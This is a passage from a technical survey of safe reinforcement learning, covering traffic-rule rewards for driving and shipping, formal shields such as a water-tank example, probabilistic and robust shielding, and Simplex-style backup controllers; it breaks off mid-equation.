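Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, do measure violations, though with a coarser score. Their student is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and text and outputs steering and throttle. They trained it on three parts of the UK Highway Code:

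- **Rule 125, safe speed.** The road layout, other road users, weather and visibility each set a speed threshold, and the lowest one applies.
- **Rule 126, following distance.** A base stopping distance is multiplied by the largest of four factors for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle.
- **Rule H, hierarchy of road users.** The car has to start slowing down for pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations, for example at zebra crossings.

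The student first learned to copy an automated expert from about 20,000 images made in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the student proposed four actions for each image, and a simple model of the car's motion projected where each would lead. A second, fixed network described the scene in terms such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing", and a logic program used this description to determine which rules applied. Each action scored +1 for a rule it satisfied, −1 for a rule it broke and 0 for a rule that did not apply. The reward was the average score over the applicable rules, plus a small bonus for the share satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from the expert's action. If two rules applied, the reward before the penalty was 1.05 for satisfying both and 0.025 for satisfying only one.

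On about 3,600 new images, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best of three training algorithms. The gains differed greatly between the rules:

| Rule | Score after copying the expert | Score after rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy of road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

When the student had only copied the expert, it never slowed down when it had to give way. Rule training corrected this completely. On icy roads, only 43.6% of the student's actions had complied with the speed rule, because the expert did not always follow the rules either. Rule training fixed this too. Following distance hardly improved, and its score of 0.80 means about one action in ten still left too small a gap. Dagda and colleagues suggest that this rule is harder because the required gap keeps changing with the car ahead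 and the conditions, whereas giving way needs a single clear response.

They also removed one rule at a time from the reward and concluded that each mainly teaches the agent to follow that rule. Their figures only partly support this. Violations of the hierarchy rule rose from 0 to 6.1% when that rule was removed, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule.

In these tests, the student proposed actions for recorded images and never drove. The tests used the same rule checks as its training, so a mistake in the scene description could distort both in the same way. The hierarchy check also requires only that the car begin to slow down, not that it give way.

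### Collision rules at sea

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, put the rules into a filter that leaves the student only permitted actions. Their source was the international collision regulations, known as COLREGS, which distinguish head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. One vessel may have to give way while the other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed. The stand-on rule is a natural use of "until":

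$$G\bigl(\text{stand-on} \Rightarrow (\text{no turning}\; U\; \neg\,\text{stand-on})\bigr)$$

If a crossing encounter persists, the vessel giving way must make its avoidance manoeuvre within 130 seconds and be off the collision course by 200 seconds. The manoeuvre must include a turn of at least 20 degrees so that the other crew can recognise it.

At each decision, the system works out which rule applies and searches for manoeuvres that comply with it. The student can choose only among those. If a collision becomes likely because the other vessel does not cooperate, an emergency controller takes over.

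Krasowski and Althoff trained ten students of each type for three million steps and tested them on constructed encounters:

| Training and test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the reward, no filter | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rules in the reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Filter during training and test | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The filter reduced performance only slightly if the student had trained with it. When it was added after training, it cut the success rate almost in half, probably because it forced the vessel into situations the student had rarely seen. On 49 encounters from real traffic data, which were less critical, adding the filter after training lowered the success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

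The proof covers the formalised rules for encounters between two vessels, but not the quality of the emergency manoeuvre, because the regulations never define what it means to minimise the risk of collision. The absence of collisions is therefore an experimental result.

### Four places for a rule

A designer who has a formula, or examples of good behaviour instead, can use it in four ways:

| Place | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
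|---|---|---|
| Reward term | Nothing about any particular drive | Other rewards can outweigh it |
| Cost limit | Few violations on average, if training succeeds | A single drive can still break the rule |
| Filter on actions | Every executed action complies, if the model is right and a compliant action exists | It needs a model and may block useful actions |
| Constraint inferred from experts | Behaviour close to the experts' | It inherits their habits and the errors of inference |

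The easiest way to add a rule is as a reward term, since this needs no change to the learning algorithm. But *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveys about 100 driving studies in CARLA, lists safety guarantees among the open problems.

Inference from experts is attractive where nobody has written the rule down, as with the way drivers slow near a cyclist who seems unsure. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learn a cost $\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$ for each change of state from recorded traffic. It is never negative, and a low cost means that the change looks like something a human driver would do:

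$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \propto e^{-\phi(s_t,\, s_{t+1})}$$

A planner then searches for a path that keeps $\phi$ at or below 0.05 and satisfies hand-written limits on speed, acceleration and the distance to the car in front.

Geng and colleagues report that their plans violated the learned constraint 0.0% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system itself learned the constraint used to judge the plans. The four planning methods they compared violated that constraint at rates between 0 and 0.08%, but broke the collision constraint at rates of up to 3.8%. One of the four, a cost-limit method called constrained policy optimisation, broke the collision constraint at a rate of 3.45% on the second test recording. On motorway data, the violation rates were 0% for the learned constraint and 4.58% for collisions.

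The training objective may be part of the reason. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to one depends on $\phi$, but the objective as written treats it as a constant. The best solution is then a $\phi$ that is zero everywhere, which forbids nothing.

Even a sound method can't tell from recordings alone whether drivers avoid an action because it is forbidden or because it doesn't help them. The drivers may also be poor examples. If most of them break at least one rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues found, a constraint inferred from their behaviour will permit tailgating. A person's corrections can also reveal a constraint, and unlike recordings, they mark particular actions as wrong.

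### When rules conflict

Suppose a load has fallen off a lorry and our car cannot stop in time. To avoid it, the car has to cross a solid line into an empty lane. It has three options, with these margins:

| Manoeuvre | Margin to the obstacle | Margin to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | −4 m | +0.5 m |
| Brake and cross slightly | +0.8 m | −0.6 m |
| Cross completely | +2 m | −3 m |

If the reward adds the two margins with equal weight, the slight crossing scores highest, at 0.2. If the designer has given the line ten times the weight, perhaps because the student kept drifting over it, braking in lane scores highest, at +1, and the car hits the load.

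A *rulebook* avoids this by ranking the rules. If any manoeuvre satisfies the top rule, the car rejects those that break it. From the rest, it picks the one that breaks the next rule least. This again selects the slight crossing, whatever the weights. The ranking has to compare only violations, not spare margin. Otherwise the car would choose the complete crossing, because 2 m of clearance is more than 0.8 m.

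Huang, Mair and colleagues rank the safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule about traffic to the left last. They trained on each rule separately, so their results do not show how the ranking works when rules conflict. Krasowski and Althoff put the emergency rule above the duties to give way, which they put above the duty to hold course. Such an order is essential with a filter because two conflicting rules of equal rank could leave the student with no permitted action.

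The alternative to ranking the rules is to write an exception into a rule's premise. The rule would then forbid crossing a solid line unless an obstacle blocks the lane. The car may move the same way in both cases, but the exception makes the crossing lawful, while a ranking treats it as the lesser violation, and this difference can matter to a court. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that used priorities for both exceptions and conflicts.

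Designers can also search for conflicts between rules before the student meets them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to turn each rule into a small state machine with clocks and run several together to find those that may clash. But finding a conflict does not resolve it. When three vessels meet, the collision regulations can require one to hold its course for the second and turn away for the third, without specifying which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff limited their system to two vessels for this reason, and they think regulators should fill the gap.

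### Law that is vague on purpose

One objection to turning laws into constraints is that legislators use words like "generally" so that a court can judge cases nobody foresaw, while a formula settles those cases in advance. An engineer with no authority to interpret the law may also have chosen the number in the formula.

In *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022) worked with a law firm and a car manufacturer to review more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving. They formalised 111 of the rules, 62% of those completely. The rest of the 111 depended on fewer than 60 terms that the team could not fully define. About half of these terms were vague legal concepts, so vagueness is a real obstacle to formalisation but affects a fairly small set of terms.

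For the vague terms, they wrote two versions of a rule, one that detects certain compliance and one that detects certain violation. The law says a driver must "generally" keep a safe distance, with exceptions such as driving in a convoy and moving off in dense traffic. To allow for the second exception, they counted a short gap as a certain violation only above 10 m/s. A car that follows too closely outside a convoy is therefore certainly in violation at 20 m/s, but at 8 m/s it is neither certainly compliant nor certainly in violation. A cautious designer can keep the student out of such unclear cases by accepting only certain compliance.

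The objection also has a practical answer. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping already require such systems to obey local traffic law, and a driving program has to use some distance whether or not anyone writes it down. Maierhofer and colleagues add that courts need some vagueness partly because evidence is often missing, whereas an automated car records the scene.

Westhofen and colleagues want a lawyer to accept whatever the program accepts as compliant, though they do not expect the two ever to agree on every case. This requires the program and the lawyer to use words in the same way. For example, a lawyer may count something without road wheels as a vehicle, while an engineer trains the camera system only on vehicles with road wheels. The car could then break the distance rule near rail vehicles even though the formula is correct.

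## Shields computed from a specification

A computer can derive a teacher, called a shield, from a rule written as a formula. Alshiekh and colleagues explain how to construct one using the example of a hot water tank, which is small enough to work through by hand.

The tank holds 100 litres and loses between 0 and 1 litre per second. A valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The student's task is to save energy, and it must learn for itself how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield needs information only about the water and the valve.

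With one time step per second, the specification is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\;\; & G\bigl((\text{open} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{closed}) \Rightarrow \bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{closed} \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{closed}\bigr) \\
\wedge\;\; & G\bigl((\text{closed} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{open}) \Rightarrow \bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{open} \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{open}\bigr)
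\end{aligned}
$$

Under the second line, if a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. The last line is the same rule for opening.

### From a formula to a game

The computer first turns the specification into a *safety automaton*, a machine that reads what happens at each step and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the specification. For the tank, the automaton has to track the valve's setting and whether that setting has lasted one second, two seconds, or at least three. The method works only for specifications whose violations always show up after a finite time. It doesn't work for "the tank is eventually full", which could still come true however long one has waited.

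The computer also needs a coarse model of the environment, which lists what can happen without saying how likely it is. When the valve is open, the level rises by 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) to 2 litres (2 in, none out) per second. When it is closed, the level falls by 0 to 1 litre per second. The model must include every event that can occur in the real tank, though it may also include some that never do.

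The automaton and the model together define a game between the environment and the system. Each of the game's 602 states records the automaton's memory and the water level. At every step, the environment picks any observation the model permits, and the system then opens or closes the valve. The system loses if the automaton enters its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case.

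If something happens that the model rules out, the system wins automatically, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The guarantee therefore holds only in those environments, and the shield may fail if, for example, a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second.

The next step is to find the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The calculation starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which the system has not lost, and then repeats

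$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next state of the game. Each pass removes the states in which some observation would leave the system without an action that stays in the set. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is $W$. It is the counterpart, for a finite game, of the viability kernel. The shield permits an action if, and only if, it leads to a state in $W$.

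### Why the valve must not open above 93 litres

Suppose the level is 94 litres and the student proposes to open the valve. The valve must then stay open for three seconds. If water comes in at the maximum rate of 2 litres per second and nobody uses any, the level could reach 100, which breaks the specification. From 93 litres, it would reach 99 at most, and the valve could then close. So 93 is the highest level at which opening is safe.

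Closing the valve is risky when the water level is low. Three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres, so closing the valve at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre in the tank, while closing it at 3 litres may leave none. An open valve therefore has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres.

The calculation finds this limit by working backwards. The first pass removes the state in which the level is 1 litre and the valve must stay closed for one more second. The second pass removes the state in which the level is 2 litres and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. The shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres because that can lead to the state removed in the second pass. The state with 3 litres and an open valve stays in the winning region because the system can leave the valve open.

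In whole litres, the complete shield looks like this:

| Valve | Level | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Changed less than 3 s ago | Any level in the winning region | Keep the present setting |
| Open for 3 s or more | 1 to 3 | Stay open |
| | 4 to 97 | Either |
| | 98 or 99 | Close |
| Closed for 3 s or more | 1 | Open |
| | 2 to 93 | Either |
| | 94 to 99 | Stay closed |

For most levels, the student can take any action. In the 2017 experiments, this shield took less than a second to build. Students found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but those with it did so much sooner.

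### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. One is *correctness*, which means that the student never breaks the specification and always has at least one permitted action. The proof applies the invariance argument for safety envelopes to $W$. The system starts in $W$, where for every observation at least one action keeps it in $W$, and the shield permits only such actions. The system therefore never leaves $W$, which contains no state in which the specification has been broken. This guarantee can fail only if the environment departs from the model.

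*Minimum interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. It may still block an action that is harmless in the actual environment. By construction, the model permits some sequence of events that leads from the blocked action to a violation, whatever the system does. In another environment that matches everything seen so far, every event the model permits could have some chance of occurring, and the action would then carry a risk that no later choice could remove. The shield has no information that distinguishes the two environments, so it has to block the action in both.

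This minimizes interference for a given model, but a cruder model leads to more interference. If the real tank's inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, since the level could reach only 98.5 litres. A shield built for an inflow of 2 litres per second would still forbid it.

### A list of actions or a correction

A *preemptive* shield lists the safe actions before the student chooses, and a *post-posed* shield corrects the student's choice. Both use the same winning region.

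A shield can give the student a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct an unsafe action after the student proposes it. With a list, the student never proposes an unsafe action, but the learning algorithm must handle a set of choices that changes at every step. Correction works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has stopped learning. However, the executed action can then differ from the proposed one, which may distort what the student learns, and designers disagree about whether to penalise the rejected action.

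Alshiekh and colleagues also let the student submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if every ranked action is unsafe. In a 15-by-9 grid where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, only the student that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best route. In a driving test, the car had to circle a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

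With either placement, a learning algorithm that is known to converge without a shield also converges with one, provided the student can see the shield's memory. The student needs the memory because whether the shield allows closing the valve at 50 litres, for example, may depend on when the valve last opened.

### When outcomes depend on chance

On a slippery floor, almost any step near a hole could make the student slide into it, so a shield that blocks every risky action may leave very few actions to choose from. As with safety envelopes, the usual remedy is to accept a small probability of harm.

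Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of harm if the student takes it and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from the next state. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky ones.

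Their software, TempestPy, builds such shields inside Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. They also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds from which the software generates the required model. In one of these, the student had to walk along a lava field on tiles where it slipped with a probability of 0.1. They trained some students with shields, at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and others without. Both shielded groups earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava, whereas the unshielded students learned a reasonable route but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid world, the student had to avoid an adversary on patrol. They computed the shield for an adversary that could make the worst possible move at any time, and used a threshold of zero. The shielded students quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones were caught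 more and more often. Each result is an average over only five runs.

Pranger and Könighofer write that such a shield provably enforces its threshold. If the threshold is above zero, however, this is true only of individual actions, and the risks of several permitted actions can add up to more than the threshold. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student passes through three places with an overall risk limit of 20%. In each of the first two, the student can take a safe action or one that causes harm with a probability of 10%. In the last, a 10% risk is unavoidable.

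Taking the risky action in the first place and playing safe afterwards gives a risk of

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

which is within the limit, so the shield permits it. In the second place, the same calculation again gives 0.19, and the shield permits the risky action there too. But a student that takes both comes to harm with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

The check in the second place ignores the risk that the student has already taken in the first.

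Remembering past risks is not always enough either. Suppose a fair coin sends the student into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one, and the overall risk of death must not exceed 50%. A student that would choose the deadly door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, whichever room that is. A shield that never interferes with a safe student would therefore have to permit both deadly doors, but a student that always chose the deadly door would then certainly die. The shield has information only about the room the student is in, while whether the deadly door there is acceptable depends on what the student would have done in the other room. Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone.

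Designers therefore have to accept a trade-off. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the student makes the safest choices wherever the shield cannot observe them, so it never blocks a safe policy but cannot guarantee the limit. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous choices, so it keeps the limit, but it was overly cautious in the experiments. Suppose that at the first of the three places the student tosses a coin between the safe and the risky action. If it plays safe from then on, its total risk is 14.5%, so the optimistic shield lets it continue. If it takes every later risk, the total is about 23%, so the pessimistic shield steps in.

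Heck and colleagues prefer to decide in advance which risks to allow, for example the deadly door on the left but not the one on the right. They call a shield *saturated* when it cannot permit anything more without exceeding the limit. In practice they approach saturation gradually, adding choices from recorded runs one at a time and keeping each only if the worst case stays within the limit. The shield can also grow while the student is learning, but only between episodes, because a shield that decided during an episode would permit the deadly door in whichever room the student happened to enter.

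They tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem. These are the results for a drone that ignored safety, on the smaller map with a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of harm | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Blocks every risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold for each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Grows between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
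| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The threshold shield permitted everything, both here and in the power management problem, where the probability of harm remained 47.9% even when the limit was 1%. The new shields kept the probability of harm within every limit, but they need a complete model with exact probabilities and usually take about 40,000 construction steps to get close to their final permissiveness.

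### Uncertain probabilities

Exact probabilities are rarely available. If a robot has tried an action 100 times without slipping, the obvious estimate of the slip probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%. A shield that relies on the estimate of zero may permit an action that is too dangerous.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield that assumes the worst probabilities within such intervals. It keeps a *violation budget* $y$, the probability of harm that the student may still incur. Along with an action, the student proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every state that might come next, and the shield accepts the proposal if

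$$\max_{P}\, \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v(s') \le y$$

where the maximum is over all probabilities that fit the data. A harmful state always costs a budget of 1, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

The budget solves the problem of the three places. The student starts with 0.2. If it takes the risky action at the first place, the possible harm uses up 0.1, and it can carry forward at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The risky action at the second place needs 0.19, so the shield rejects it. A student that took the safe action at the first place still has its full 0.2, so it may take the risky action at the second.

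Under mild assumptions, the team proves that this shield accepts every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues, because here the student must declare its budgets in advance. In the two-room example, it must specify before the coin lands which room gets the budget for the deadly door.

The tests covered a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety threshold wherever they could be built. Shields based on simple estimates often missed it with small or moderate numbers of samples. With too little data, the intervals in a slippery version of Pacman were so wide that no robust shield existed. The measured safety rates come from 15 episodes for each of three training runs, which is enough to expose a bad shield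 but not to confirm a small failure rate. The method also needs a simulator in which it can try every action safely beforehand.

### Learning the model along the way

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not use this simulator. Their system is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates while the student learns. It computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

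Uncertainty about risk creates a conflict between safety and exploration. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the student never tries it, the interval never narrows, and the action stays blocked even if its true risk is 10%. An optimistic shield permits the action, which lets the student gather data about it, but the true risk may be above the limit.

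Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield, but at each step the student has a 5% chance of taking a random action from the full set, including actions the shield forbids. That is about five unprotected steps in an episode of 100. When they restricted the random actions to permitted ones, the students missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The team acknowledges that using this method on a real machine would mean accepting some violations during training.

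In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. The adaptive shield helped most in a task where the student collected rewards near a gravity well. The final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, about 4% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with the shield given the true probabilities. However, the student with the adaptive shield earned less than half as much reward as the student whose shield was given the true probabilities (8.3 against 19.9).

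Caution did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the student first found a mediocre route and gathered a lot of data on it. The robust shield then rated this route safer than routes with less data and kept the student on it, even when a better one might have existed.

For systems that move continuously, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to learn the motion. A backup policy, which must exist before learning begins, takes over when necessary. The paper proves that the system is safe with high probability if the model is properly calibrated.

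### How far ahead to look

The work of analysing every action in every state in advance grows exponentially, as the grids of reachability analysis do, which limits TempestPy to small state spaces. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) instead computes the shield while the student is moving, and only for the situations it might face next. The paper tests this on a two-player version of the game Snake, where a snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While the snake crawled along a corridor, the shield computed the risks at the next crossing. Computing them for up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, whereas an earlier method had needed about six hours to prepare a 10-step shield for a similar problem.

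The time needed to compute the shield's answer grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no guaranteed upper limit. The student must be able to wait if the answer is late, which is possible in a slowed-down game of Snake but not when driving a car on a motorway.

A shield that looks only a short way ahead can also miss a danger entirely. Brorholt and colleagues built a task in which the student chooses one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but is dangerous. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the student chose the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. When it looked ahead 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. The right distance depends on how long a danger takes to appear, which a designer may not know beforehand.

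### The need for a model

The main objection to shields is that they require a model of the danger before learning starts. Reinforcement learning is attractive largely because it can work without a model, and engineers who could describe the environment accurately might not need reinforcement learning.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback of their method but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, deciding which actions to allow requires some knowledge of how the environment behaves. They add that the model can be very coarse. The shield for the water tank contains nothing about the heater, and the one for the car in the driving test receives only information about which sides of the car are close to a wall.

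A shield computed from a specification suits anyone who wants safety from the first step, which trial and error cannot provide. The model used to compute it can be coarse, but it has to be right about the danger. For a water tank, for example, someone has to establish that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second. The equivalent limits for traffic or crowds are much harder to find.

Adaptive shields reduce what engineers need to know in advance. Brorholt and colleagues' system can start without any transition probabilities, but it needs a complete list of possible transitions. If the list omits a fall through a hole in the floor, the system will not discover it from more data about the listed transitions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also learn the list from samples if they assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. They need this assumption because no number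 of trials could otherwise prove that a transition is impossible.

An earlier design by Pranger and others can correct a wrong or incomplete model. According to *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), the system refines its model from observations made while running and periodically computes a new shield. Until the next update, the student acts under a shield built from the old model.

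## Backup controllers as teachers

A shield works through a finite list of states, which suits a water tank but not a four-legged robot on rough ground. Engineers usually have equations of motion for such a robot and can use them to design a backup controller. Control engineers used backup controllers to guard against untrusted software long before anyone used them to teach a learning program.

### The Simplex architecture

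The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down. The paper describes a factory that never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to its control code had stopped production. Running three copies of the program and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one copy, the two old ones outvote it, however good it is. If they upgrade two, the new copies outvote the old one even when the new version has a bug. Sha and colleagues call this the *upgrade paradox*.

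Sha and colleagues' solution was to check whether the physical system stayed within its constraints, rather than compare the programs' outputs. A new program may behave quite differently from the old one as long as the machine remains safe; otherwise, a trusted safety controller takes over. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. They reported that these changes could improve the control but could not make it worse.

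Simplex therefore has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting programs. A fast, unverified program is safe to use if a checker confirms that its list is in order and a slow, verified program can do the job when it is not. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so the monitor checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can handle. If it would, the monitor allows the command, even if it is incorrect.

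Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft where the secondary one could still stabilise it.

A learning program suits the role of the unverified controller because each update changes it and would invalidate any earlier proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its protection of such programs while they run on Simplex.

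Most of the engineering effort goes into the switch and the proof that the backup works. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system. Some of this work can be automated. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the rule from the proof that the backup is safe. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) compute the states from which the backup can recover, then look for a rule that leaves the advanced controller in charge for as long as possible. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with run-time checks, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

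### Switching and minimal correction

Simplex replaces the whole action. A *barrier filter* changes it as little as possible. It uses the function $h(s)$ that defines an explicit envelope and limits how fast this margin may shrink. Hamilton and colleagues write the filter as a search for the permitted action closest to the student's. For a system that moves in steps and may lose at most half its margin in each, the filter solves

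$$\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{student}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\bigl(f(s,u)\bigr) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,h(s)$$

Suppose the state is a single number that follows $x' = x + u$ and must not exceed 10, so the margin is $h = 10 - x$. At $x = 8$ the margin is 2, and the student proposes $u = 1.9$. A switch that only checks the next state allows this, because 9.9 is still below 10. The filter requires a remaining margin of at least 1, so it reduces the action to 1 and the state moves to 9.

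If the student proposes 3 instead, the switch rejects it and executes the backup's action, perhaps $-1$, which takes the state to 7. The filter again executes 1, so the student still moves in the direction it chose, but more slowly.

At first, the filter also leaves more room for disturbances. A gust that adds 0.5 would push the switched system from 9.9 to 10.4, past the limit, but would push the filtered system only from 9 to 9.5. If the student keeps pushing toward the limit, however, the filter lets the state rise to 9.5 and then 9.75, where the same gust would break the limit. A barrier filter therefore needs a buffer zone as much as a switch does.

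Near the limit, a filter gives the student the smallest permitted correction, whereas a backup controller can steer the system back towards the middle over many steps, and the student can learn from the whole manoeuvre. The next two systems both use a switch.

### The Safe Continual Learning Machine

Cao and colleagues call their 2024 system the Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine. Its student trains in a simulator, then keeps learning on the real machine, where friction and delays differ from those in the simulation. The student's action is the sum of a fixed command from a simple physical model and a correction from a neural network, which is the only part that learns.

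The trigger uses $V(s) = s^\top P s$, which is 0 at the target state and 1 on the surface of the ellipsoidal envelope. On the four-legged robot, the teacher took over when $V$ reached 0.65. Since $V$ grows with the square of the distance from the target, this is about 81% of the way from the target to the surface.

The teacher then keeps control for a fixed number of steps, ten on the robot. This gives the student more room for error when it resumes and a longer run of safe actions to learn from. A designer can calculate the number of steps from how quickly the teacher approaches its own target. For example, if each step reduces the squared distance to that target by at least 10%, the squared distance falls to a tenth of its initial value within 22 steps.

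Cao and colleagues store the teacher's actions as if the student had chosen them. If the teacher executes a command of 6 in a state where the fixed part of the student's policy would have contributed 4, they record the remaining 2 as the network's output, along with the safe state that followed. These corrected steps go into the same replay buffer as all the others, and the training algorithm samples uniformly from it.

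They first tested the system on a simulated cart-pole, in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The cart had to stay within 0.9 m of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (46 degrees) of upright. To imitate the gap between simulator and reality, they set the friction outside the range used in the first round of training. After two further episodes of learning, they compared students from three starting positions. The system stayed inside the envelope when the student had a teacher and left it when the student had none, whether or not that student had continued to learn. Tests after three, four and five episodes gave the same result.

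The student had learned in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. With the teacher, the robot stayed within its limits from the first 15-second episode. Cao and colleagues report that without a teacher, neither the simulator-trained student nor one that had learned on the robot for 20 episodes was reliably safe.

### Real-DRL

The later system, Real-DRL, can train a student from scratch. Mao and colleagues also changed when the teacher hands back control and how the student uses the teacher's experience. The teacher still takes over at the edge of the learning region, but the student regains control as soon as the state is back inside, so an override can last one step or many.

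When the trigger fires, the computer

1. reads the latest state and recalculates a linear approximation of the equations of motion around it,
2. sets a target between the present state and the centre, for example 0.21 m for a cart that has reached 0.7 m,
3. solves a set of matrix inequalities for the patch and the teacher's controller, and
4. applies a command proportional to the remaining distance from the target.

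In the team's measurements, the third step took 14 ms on a desktop computer, 36 ms on an NVIDIA Jetson board of the kind used in robots, and 150 ms on a Raspberry Pi. The robot's sensors produce a reading every 33 ms, so on the smaller computers the new controller arrives at least one reading late, and the buffer zone has to cover this delay.

### What the proof requires

Besides the bound on model error, written $\kappa$ here, the proof needs the designer's settings to satisfy

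$$\eta < \theta + \chi\eta < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1+\phi)\,\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\phi} < \frac{(1-\chi)^2\eta^2}{\theta^2}$$

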